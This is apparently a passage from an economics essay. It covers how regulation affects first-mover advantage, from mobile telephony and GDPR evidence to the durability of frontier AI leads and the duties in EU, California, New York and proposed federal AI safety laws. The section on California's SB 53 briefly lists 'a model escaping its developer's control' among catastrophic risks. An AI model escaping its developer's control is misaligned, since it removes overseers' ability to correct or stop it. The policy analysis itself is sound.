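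In mobile telephony, the date of the license affected followers' market share more than these later corrections did. By the European estimates, a single follower that entered when 10% of people had mobile phones gained about 15 points more market share than one that entered when 70% did. Number portability reduced the combined share of the two largest operators by about four points, and that gain was split among all their rivals. A government that wanted followers to succeed had its best chance before most customers had chosen an operator.

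Timing mattered less in telephone equipment because the new manufacturers did not have to win customers away from AT&T's network. Someone could buy a rival's answering machine and remain an AT&T customer. Once the device could legally connect, its manufacturer needed nothing more from AT&T. MCI, however, relied on AT&T's local companies to carry part of every call. A technical standard alone would not have been enough, because MCI also needed those companies to have a lasting duty to connect its calls. It got equal treatment only after AT&T, its competitor, no longer owned them.

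The FCC was able to write a good equipment standard because engineers knew how a device could damage a telephone network and could measure each kind of damage in a laboratory. AT&T could have published limits on this damage itself after 1968, when the FCC invited it to set standards, but it chose to require protective devices instead.

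## What did Europe's privacy law do to competition?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best-measured recent case of a law that put the same duties on every software company at once. It covers far more companies than the FCC's equipment limits did and is much vaguer than those limits, which a manufacturer could check by testing a telephone in a laboratory.

The GDPR requires any organization that handles personal data about people in the EU to have a legal basis for doing so, such as consent. The organization must also keep the data secure, audit how it uses the data, report breaches, and let people see, correct, move or delete their data. Regulators can fine violators up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater.

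The EU passed the law in April 2016, and regulators could enforce it from May 25, 2018. According to slides by the economist Diego Jiménez Hernández, it affected more than 20 million firms and had no minimum firm size. California's vetoed AI bill, by contrast, would have covered only developers above a compute threshold. No company had to wait for approval under the EU law, so any effect on competition had to come through costs or customers' choices.

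Johnson and Shriver, in *Data minimization & concentration*, list three ways the law could favor large firms. Large firms have more money and staff for compliance. Business customers may drop small suppliers and keep large ones, because the large ones have better products or seem safer legally. People may also be more willing to share their data with a company they recognize.

### How websites chose their suppliers

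A news website might use one outside company to sell its ads and another to count its visitors. These vendors often receive personal data, such as a cookie that identifies the visitor, so each one adds to the website's legal risk.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, used software to open more than 27,000 popular websites as if from France and record which vendors each page contacted. They did this 14 times between May 23 and December 3, 2018. The average website used 14.5 vendors just before the law's compliance deadline and 12.4 a week after it, a drop of 15%. Three-quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline.

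The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squares of vendors' percentage market shares. Four equal firms would score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly would score 10,000. Across all vendors the index rose 17%, from 146 to 171. Those scores are low partly because they combine vendors that do different jobs. In visitor measurement, which Google Analytics dominates, the index rose from 4,116 to 4,355. American regulators at the time called any market above 2,500 "highly concentrated".

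Google and Facebook account for the overall increase in concentration. Among all other vendors, concentration fell by 6%. Google and Facebook also lost websites, but proportionally fewer than their rivals did. When a website had used both Google's ad platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. In social media, websites that dropped either Facebook or a competitor kept Facebook 87.2% of the time.

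It's less clear why websites preferred them. In 2018 neither company had joined the industry's system for passing on visitors' consent choices, so they were harder to use legally than many rivals. Websites may have kept them mainly because they brought in more money.

### Did consent favor large firms?

Johnson and colleagues found little evidence for the theory that websites will want a short list of familiar vendors if they have to name them when asking for consent. Concentration rose by about 25 points both on websites that used a consent or cookie-notice tool and on those that did not.

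But websites had hardly begun to follow the law's consent rules. A survey of 1,000 popular European websites in August 2018 found none that named its vendors in the first consent box, and many websites contacted vendors before the visitor had agreed to anything. Regulators first issued fines over these practices in December 2020, when France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Consent might favor large firms more if websites followed the rules.

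Visitors' behavior gives some support to the theory. *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021) reports that popular websites lost a smaller share of their usage after the GDPR than less popular ones did. People may be more willing to tolerate consent requests on websites they know, though the study measured usage, not consent.

### What compliance cost

*Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) uses data from 2011 to 2020 on 276,638 patent-holding firms outside the EU. It compares firms in industries that sold a lot to European consumers with firms in industries that sold little, before and after 2018. Among information and communications companies, those more exposed to Europe saw profits fall by 2.1%, while their sales did not change. This suggests that the law raised costs and did not drive customers away. One-off expenses and wage bills rose.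 Across all industries, the effect on profits was not statistically significant.

The evidence on firm size is weaker. When Frey and Presidente added European firms and sorted the sample by number of employees, smaller firms lost about two percentage points more profit than larger ones. They found no difference when they sorted by sales. Their database contains few small firms, and they advise caution about these results.

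Much larger figures from an earlier version of the study still circulate, though the published paper has replaced them. *The GDPR effect*, a column by Frey and Presidente on the earlier version, reported an 8% fall in profits. Tech Monitor reported that profits fell about 12% at small IT firms and 4.6% at large ones.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses more direct data. A large cloud-computing company provided monthly records of how much data its customers stored and how much computing they bought. The study compares about 37,000 firms that used data centers only in Europe or only in the United States, matched by industry and earlier cloud use. By the second year of the GDPR, European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than similar American firms.

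Demirer and colleagues then used a model to estimate what rise in the cost of data would make firms cut back this much. Firms mostly use data and computing together, so they can't easily replace data with computing. The model implies that the GDPR raised the cost of data by 22%. But data makes up less than a quarter of what these firms spend on data and computing combined, and that spending is a small part of their total costs. Total production costs therefore rose by only 0.1% in manufacturing and 0.6% in software.

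The cost of data rose less for larger firms, even though the estimate covers only variable costs, such as answering customers' requests to delete their data. Fixed compliance costs, such as a data protection officer's salary, add to this and weigh more on small firms, as in the earlier $10 million example. Surveys cited by Demirer and colleagues put the total cost of compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for the largest. At those figures, a company with $20 million in revenue would spend 8.5% of it on compliance, while one with $20 billion would spend 0.35%.

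### Apps that left and apps that never arrived

The largest estimates come from Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They checked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. Normally about 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter, but 600,000 did in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. The number of available apps fell by about a third from a peak of 2.8 million, and 47% fewer new apps entered the store.

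In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The survey left out developers who had quit the business.

The study has no good control group. Over the following year, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 38 to 50% of apps from developers in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan. The GDPR covers foreign developers with European users, so it may have caused those exits too, but there are other possible causes. Google, for example, removed more than 700,000 apps in 2017 for breaking its rules. Janßen and colleagues reply that Google's crackdowns came well before or well after the jump in exits, and that entry also halved on Apple's store. Their argument about timing is good, but I trust the direction of the effect more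 than its exact size.

The usual reply is that the apps that left were no great loss, since together they had only about 3% of total usage. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to contacts or location, were also more likely to disappear within a quarter (30%, against 16% for other apps). Losing an intrusive app that hardly anyone used may be an improvement.

That reply is weaker for apps that were never released. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as entry overall. Developers seem to be poor at predicting which apps will succeed, so when half of them give up, many apps that would have become popular are lost too.

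### Which effects lasted

| Outcome | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | −15% after a week | No change after 27 weeks |
| Concentration, all vendors | +17% after a week | +0.6% after 27 weeks |
| Concentration, advertising vendors | +25% after a week | +6% after 27 weeks |
| Profits of exposed technology firms | −2.1% from 2018 | Not statistically significant from 2019 |
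| Weekly website visits | −5% after 3 months | −10% after 18 months |
| New Play Store apps per quarter | From about 200,000 to 100,000 by late 2018 | About 60,000 in 2020 |

Websites probably went back to using more vendors partly because nobody was fining them. The recovery may be less complete than it looks, because vendor use had grown by 6% in the year before the GDPR and might have been higher by the end of 2018 without the law. Advertising, which regulators watched most closely, was the main category that stayed more concentrated.

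The effect on profits faded, which is consistent with firms paying mostly one-off costs. But Frey and Presidente had only about half the usual number of observations for 2019 and almost none for 2020, which makes a lasting effect harder to detect.

The figures for website visits come from *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024), which covers 6,387 websites. The smallest websites lost the most, although use rose at nearly a quarter of all the websites. Stored data also kept falling, and NBER's *Firm Responses to the EU's Data Privacy Requirements* shows the gap between European and American firms reaching about 35% after seven quarters. The low number of new apps in 2020 is harder to attribute to the GDPR, because Google had tightened its review of new apps in late 2019.

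The law also created business for new companies, including makers of software that manages website visitors' consent. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) counted fewer than 20 such products before the GDPR. The early leader, Iubenda, had more than 40% of the websites that used one, but newcomers such as OneTrust and Cookiebot quickly eroded its lead because the law brought in so many new customers. By 2021, fewer than ten new products were arriving each year.

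### How much privacy the law bought

These effects on firms don't measure the benefit to the public. The 26% fall in stored data is a cost in Demirer and colleagues' model, but the GDPR was partly meant to make companies keep less personal data. The study's records don't show which data the firms deleted or stopped collecting.

Janßen and colleagues tried to compare what app users gained in privacy with what they lost in choice. The average app asked for 1.42 sensitive permissions before the GDPR and 1.32 after. Earlier studies had valued avoiding one such permission at between $0.25 and $2.50 a year. For someone with 45 apps, the privacy gain is worth at most 45 × 0.10 × $2.50, or about $11 a year. They estimated that the same person would eventually lose about $29 a year from having fewer apps to choose from.

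The $29 estimate holds only if developers cannot predict success at all. If they can predict it slightly, as the data suggest, the loss is closer to $16. Janßen and colleagues also have little confidence in the dollar value of their estimates, because they had no good way to measure how users respond to prices. Counting permissions leaves out other benefits of the law, such as better security and the right to have data deleted.

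Other evidence on privacy is not very encouraging. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no large change in how widely outside companies tracked people through apps on the UK Play Store. Gains may come more slowly, since Frey and Presidente found that companies filed more patents in privacy-related technology. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) suggests that closer scrutiny could push smaller firms to compete on privacy.

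### Why the burden fell unevenly

The GDPR requires companies to take "appropriate" measures to protect data, given the risks and the cost. A large company can pay lawyers to decide which measures are appropriate. Among the German app developers, 36% said they did not know enough about the law's details.

The law bases its maximum fine on worldwide revenue, so a company with $1 billion in worldwide revenue faces a maximum fine of $40 million whether it earns $50 million or $900 million of that revenue in Europe. Johnson and colleagues found that websites with a small share of European visitors dropped about twice as many vendors as those with a large share, and they suspect that the basis for the fines explains the difference.

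The law is also harder on companies that get personal data through another business than on those that collect it from their own customers, as *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) explains. Google and Facebook collect a great deal of data directly from their users, while a small advertising company usually depends on other companies' websites. Small advertising companies had to convince each website that they were worth the legal risk, and in 2018 many websites dropped them because that was easier than checking whether they were.

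## How much does being first help a frontier AI developer?

The GDPR was easier on companies that already had their own users, such as Google and Facebook. A frontier AI developer with many users might benefit from them more directly, by training its next model on what they ask and how they react to the answers. It might also speed up its research with its best model, make it inconvenient for customers to leave, or secure chips and staff before its rivals do.

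OpenAI, the obvious test case, bet on large language models before anyone else and released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), its models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, including sales through Microsoft, its main investor. Google DeepMind had 7%. They credited OpenAI's early start, but thought it was too soon to know whether the leaders could keep their advantage.

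### User data

If thousands of people correct a chatbot's answer about the same tax form, the developer can train the next version to answer differently. A better model attracts more users, who supply more data. In *AI Safety and Competition*, which models when rival companies release their AI, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) count this loop among the sources of first-mover advantage. They expect it to matter most for specialized work and for unusual requests, which a developer can't easily anticipate. In *Layered Data Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) argues that market power now comes less from owning a large stock of data than from controlling who gets future data, and that this control keeps new competitors out. Her main example is Google's illegal monopoly in search.

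The economists Hagiu and Wright are more doubtful. Their paper *Is knowledge power?* gives seven reasons why customer data may bring no lasting advantage. One is that extra data may soon stop helping. Smart thermostats need only a modest period of use to learn what temperature people like, so Nest, which made the first one, now faces strong competition.

How much a leader gains from having more user conversations depends on how quickly the benefit of more conversations levels off. Suppose a company that has learned from n conversations gets a share n/(n + k) of the possible benefit, where k is the number of conversations that yields half of it. The leader has 100 million conversations and the follower has 10 million. If k is 1 million, the leader gets 99% of the benefit and the follower 91%, which is close enough to compete. If k is 30 million, the leader gets 77% and the follower 25%.

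Hagiu and Wright also point out that rivals can often buy similar data or copy the improvements that came from it. But they make an exception for products where rare failures are very damaging. A self-driving system that handles 99% of situations is worth far less than one that handles 99.99%, and closing that gap takes an enormous amount of driving. AI agents that move money or run equipment may be similar.

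For general-purpose models, the doubts look stronger so far. Korinek and Vipra say that user data is not the main source of improvement, and that developers increasingly train on synthetic (model-generated) data. Many companies with far fewer users than OpenAI have also built models about as good.

### AI that speeds up its maker's research

A company with a better model can use it to write code and run experiments for the next one. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. It could keep widening the company's lead, as long as improvements don't become harder to find too quickly.

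The best evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic gave it about 11 weeks of access to internal data in 2026. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the change. METR confidently ruled out growth in training computation as the cause. But the doubling might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. The estimate was also quite uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

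A leader that speeds up extends its lead only if its rivals don't speed up as much. Suppose a follower is four months behind. If both companies double their pace, the follower needs only two months to reach the leader's current level. If only the leader doubles its pace, then after a year the follower would need another 16 months to reach the level the leader has by then.

METR studied one company, so its report can't show which of these is happening. Programmers at rival companies also use AI, including models their companies can buy from each other or download. The know-how for using AI in research may be harder to get. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's heavy redactions to METR's report partly by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others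 "a roadmap" for going faster. Of all the proposed advantages, this one has the most potential to turn a small lead into a large one, but nobody has yet measured it across competing companies.

### Switching costs and stored context

A personal AI agent learns its user's habits, projects and preferences, so someone who moves to a rival has to teach the new agent from scratch. According to *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), businesses have more to replace, including fine-tuned models, prompt libraries and software connected to one supplier.

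Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, distinguishes learning that improves a product for everyone from learning that improves it for one user. A company's customized version of ChatGPT improves as employees use it, but OpenAI keeps what that version learns separate from its general model. The improvement makes the company less likely to switch suppliers, but it doesn't help OpenAI win new customers, because no supplier has learned from their use yet.

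Switching costs protect a leader most when the market has stopped growing. Later mobile operators did well while many people still had no phone. AI companies' revenues have been multiplying every year, which suggests that many customers are still choosing a supplier or deciding how much to spend with each.

Korinek and Vipra suggest that common standards for the interfaces through which business software calls a model could make it easier to switch between models. They also suggest services that offer several models for one flat fee, because a monthly subscription to one chatbot discourages people from paying for a second.

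Lock-in may affect safety as well as competition. In Burnat and Davidson's theoretical model, a customer who can't easily leave has less reason to look for faults, and the supplier then does less to prevent them. In their worked example, lower switching costs cut the chance of harm from 37% to 27%. Those numbers come from assumed inputs, but the reasoning applies to any supplier whose customers have few alternatives.

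### The rising cost of training

Training is a fixed cost, because a model costs the same to train whether it has a thousand users or a billion. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computation to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023 and that such spending had roughly tripled every year. Three more years at that rate would bring the cost to about $3.8 billion.

If the cost of staying at the frontier grows faster than the market, fewer developers can survive. Suppose customers pay $60 billion a year beyond the cost of running the models, and each developer must spend $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can support six developers. If the market then doubles while the cost of staying at the frontier triples, it can support four.

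These costs favor rich companies more than early ones. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model ranked among the top three in a popular comparison. Inflection, which started earlier, gave up most of its staff to Microsoft in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal.

Matching an older model has also become much cheaper. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* explains that better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. A follower that learns the newer methods can therefore spend less than the leader did.

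The index combines results from many tests into one score. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026. By Epoch AI's estimates, it took about a quarter as much computation to train as the original GPT-4 and scored 148, compared with GPT-4's 126. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 and may have taken 11 times as much computation to train as Kimi K2.5, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

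The final training run is only part of the cost, however. Developers also run many experiments to find out what works, which Korinek and Vipra note are usually left out of cost estimates. A company that wants to take the lead has to pay for its own experiments, while a follower can skip some of them if it learns what the leader found.

### Chips, staff and training data

Lieberman and Montgomery list early control of scarce assets as one of three sources of first-mover advantage. Chips are scarce, and most frontier developers rely on data-center graphics chips, a market in which Nvidia had a 98% share by one estimate that Korinek and Vipra cite. But this mainly gives power to Nvidia. Google came to chatbots later than OpenAI, yet it depends less on Nvidia than OpenAI did when it started, because Google designs its own AI chips.

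OpenAI has tried to keep other resources from its rivals. When it raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, it barred investors, including Nvidia, from funding competitors. Anthropic nevertheless has backing from Alphabet and Amazon, and xAI could draw on Musk's money and data from his social network, X.

Skilled researchers prefer to work where they have plenty of computing power and good colleagues, so a new company usually has to pay more to attract them. But staff can leave with what they know. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company briefly had the top-ranked model in 2024.

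Training data may give early companies a more lasting advantage. Many websites let anyone copy their text until generative AI became popular. Korinek and Vipra cite a 2024 study finding that 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. A company that copied those sites earlier may still have the text, while a new one would have to pay for it or do without. Google and Meta also own large stocks of videos and posts, which give them an advantage regardless of when they started training language models.

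### How quickly followers catch up

GPT-4 had a clear technical lead in September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra released the first draft of their study. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had released models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, where people compare two models' answers without being told which model wrote each.

The top of the ranking was also close. OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points, and the formula for converting points into probabilities is

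P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

where Δ is the difference in points. A 37-point lead means that people preferred OpenAI's answer about 55% of the time. Over the original GPT-4, the same OpenAI model had a lead of 154 points, or a 71% chance of winning. Being about 18 months newer mattered more than being made by the first company.

The lead has since changed hands repeatedly. The table lists the models that took first place from another company on Epoch AI's index, starting with GPT-5.

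| Release date | Company | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| November 18, 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 |
| December 11, 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 |
| February 19, 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
| March 5, 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 |

The shortest of these leads lasted two weeks, and the longest completed one lasted about three and a half months. These figures may exaggerate the differences between successive leaders, whose margins of error overlap heavily. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was first on a different index by June 2026. By comparison, the first high-risk medical device of each kind was the only one on the market for 3.8 years on average.

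Open-weight models have generally stayed months behind the best closed models. Between January and May 2026, the best open models trailed by an average of four months, up from three in the years before. For this estimate, Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up once the older closed model was no longer significantly better. If the open model had to score higher, the lag was six months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports lags on narrower tests of about seven months in visual reasoning in September 2026 and six to seven months in cybersecurity in October.

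Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar lag in cybersecurity, where open-weight models trailed frontier models by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The open models were also much cheaper to run.

The gap is probably larger than most of these figures suggest, because developers can tune their models for tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. It also found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since. Closed developers also have stronger models that they haven't released, and no public index can include those.

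The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If the frontier moves twice as fast as before, a follower that stays four months behind is missing twice as much progress. This matters a great deal to customers who need the best available model, but hardly at all to those with a fixed task, such as sorting invoices, once a cheap open model is good enough.

### Distillation

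Followers can catch up with less work through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A follower sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The leader may have spent heavily on experiments and human feedback to get its model to answer well, while the follower pays mainly for access and for its own training.

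OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling their models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but both American developers forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

We can't tell from public evidence how much distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up. Open models do worse on private tests, perhaps because they copied answers without gaining the same general ability, or perhaps because their developers optimized them for the public ones. Chinese developers have also published efficient training methods of their own, which would have narrowed the gap even without copying.

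A follower can't distill a model until it has access to it, which limits distillation as a way of catching up. A leader can keep its best model for internal use, sell it only to customers it has checked, or block accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, though all three reduce sales or convenience. Holding a model back can still benefit the leader, because an unreleased model can help build the next one. De Havilland didn't have that option with the Comet, since an airliner earns nothing until someone flies it.

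### First in capability, in users and in revenue

A lead in capability has been worth little by itself, because competitors have matched it within weeks or months. That could change if AI-assisted research speeds up the leader much more than its rivals. Outsiders might be slow to notice, since the clearest signs would be in the leader's unreleased models.

A lead in users has lasted longer than a lead in model quality. In November 2024 OpenAI still had far more users than its competitors, even though the best models were nearly equal. Habit probably explains much of this, and stored personal context may now add to it. But unlike telephone users, chatbot users get little direct benefit from others joining the same network. Hagiu and Wright, in *Data-enabled learning*, argue that the benefits of pooled user data are usually weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to lock people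 in. A rival could therefore win many of OpenAI's users, though its product may need to be clearly better.

A lead in revenue has been easier to challenge. Anthropic was too small to have its own entry in the 2023 figures, but by August 2026 its revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, largely from coding and agents, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. At those rates, a company with a tenth of its rival's revenue would catch up in two to two and a half years. Anthropic grew by finding work that businesses would pay a lot for, much as Boeing did by building a jet that suited the airlines.

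Anthropic may be no more likely to keep its new position than OpenAI was. Cloutier and colleagues think the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agent tasks. Revenue is also weak evidence of profit. In 2024 many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. A company that has to keep cutting prices to hold its customers may gain little from having reached them first.

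## What do frontier AI rules require, and what do they cost?

A lead in AI capability has rarely lasted more than a few months, so a rule that delayed a new model's release by four weeks could take away much of the benefit of being first. The main frontier AI laws in the European Union and the United States mostly require developers to write and publish a plan for managing severe risks and to report accidents. They do not require a regulator's approval before release. In the summer of 2026, however, the US government restricted new models without a law requiring such approval.

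### The main laws and bills

The EU AI Act applies its stricter duties to general-purpose models trained with at least 10^25 operations, as Kodama and Chen explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for staff at AI companies. California's SB 53 starts at 10^26, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would apply nationwide, use the same threshold. California's law and the federal bill include operations from later fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

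| Rule | Developers covered | Main duties | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, stricter duties | 10^25 operations or more, for a model offered in the EU | Assess and reduce severe risks, test and secure models, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| SB 53, all frontier developers | Over 10^26 operations | Publish a basic report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | None | In force |
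| SB 53, large developers | Also over $500 million in revenue the previous year | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish risk assessments in summary, report on internal use every three months | $1 million per violation | In force |
| RAISE Act | As in California | Similar, with a more detailed framework and incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
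| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | Over 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day | Bill in a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, pay for a yearly outside audit | As above | As above |
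| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier that reports at least every six months | As above | As above |

A company with $70 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $2.1 billion under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, but no more than $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but the state can fine only large developers under that law.

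New York's law changed a great deal before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, replaced that version with one close to California's. The original covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final law applies to companies with over $500 million in revenue, and the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

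Two summaries of the amended law differ on its fines. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a cap of $1 million per violation, while BillTrack50 gives $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The cost of complying is also unsettled, because New York's financial regulator can write further rules.

### What a developer has to write

All four measures center on a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework" in the American ones. In it, the developer states which dangerous capabilities it will look for, what it will do if it finds them, and how it will protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft. California's law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help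 with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

California lets developers decide how much safety is enough, but fines a large developer that breaks its own framework. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. The FRONTIER Act would require a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, a standard at least as vague as the GDPR's requirement for "appropriate" measures. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks, and a developer could not reliably estimate its costs until those were written.

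Frontier AI rules add little work for a company that already does most of what they require. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had been publishing frameworks voluntarily, so the law costs them less than it costs a newcomer writing its first. Workplace safety rules similarly cost unionized factories less than non-unionized ones.

The rules differ more on incident reporting. Suppose someone steals a model's weights and nobody gets hurt. A company that follows the EU's Code of Practice, a detailed guide to complying with the AI Act, must report the theft within five days. The FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours. In California the company would not have to report it, because SB 53 counts a theft of weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury. A company that operates in all these places will probably build one reporting system around the shortest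 deadline, so each additional law adds less work than the first.

The rules also differ on outside testing. Under the Code of Practice, independent evaluators should examine each new frontier model unless it is as safe as an existing one. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with the model before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code. Meta has not, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the act, and it may get more requests for information.

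American legislators have gone back and forth on whether to require outside evaluation. Earlier versions of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act included it, but legislators removed it from both, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Illinois has since approved SB 315, which requires it. None of the newer state bills that CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York kept SB 1047's requirement that a developer be able to shut a model down completely.

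### Which companies count as large

California sorts developers by revenue, while the FRONTIER Act uses both revenue and spending. The difference matters most for companies that raise a lot of money before they sell much. This table uses invented companies, each of which has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

| Company | Revenue last year | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Under SB 53 | Under the FRONTIER Act |
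|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded start-up | $100 million | $150 million | $2 billion | Lowest tier | Large |
| Established software company | $3 billion | $8 billion | $600 million | Large | Lowest tier |
| Research company with nothing to sell | $0 | $0 | $5 billion | Lowest tier | Lowest tier |
| Market leader | $70 billion | $100 billion | $150 billion | Large | Very large |

The FRONTIER Act comes closer to the spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer, but it would still put a research company without sales in the lowest tier, however much the company spent. Both measures also depend on the compute threshold, so neither would cover a company that reached the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, just as SB 1047 would not have covered OpenAI's small o1-mini model.

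The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to change the law to cover those models. In California, a state agency must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

The federal bill would also give existing developers more time than new ones. A company that already qualified as large when the bill became law would have a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor, while one that qualified two years later would have 90 days. Newcomers could prepare in advance and copy published frameworks, so the extra time is a smaller advantage for incumbents than grandfathering.

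### Verifiers and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act's most expensive requirement would probably be that very large developers hire an independent verification organization. The Commerce Department would license these organizations, which would have to be independent of the AI industry. A verifier would see unredacted records, assess whether the developer was controlling catastrophic risk well enough, and recommend changes. The developer would have 14 days to respond to each report, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge the response.

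A verifier could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix. It would therefore have a strong incentive to recommend more fixes than necessary. Under the bill, later regulations would determine when a developer must carry out a recommendation, and that could affect costs more than the verifier's fee does.

Under the bill, a developer could release a model without the verifier's consent, but the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to stop a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. An order could stop a company from developing a model, using it internally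 or selling it. The company could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. In September it was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, and Trahan began to rewrite the bill. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

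The original bill and Trahan's outline of November 19 seem to differ mainly on state laws. The original bill would stop states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, so developers would have one set of rules to meet. Trahan's outline would keep any state law that is stricter than the federal one, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains. Developers would then have to meet those state laws as well as the federal rules.

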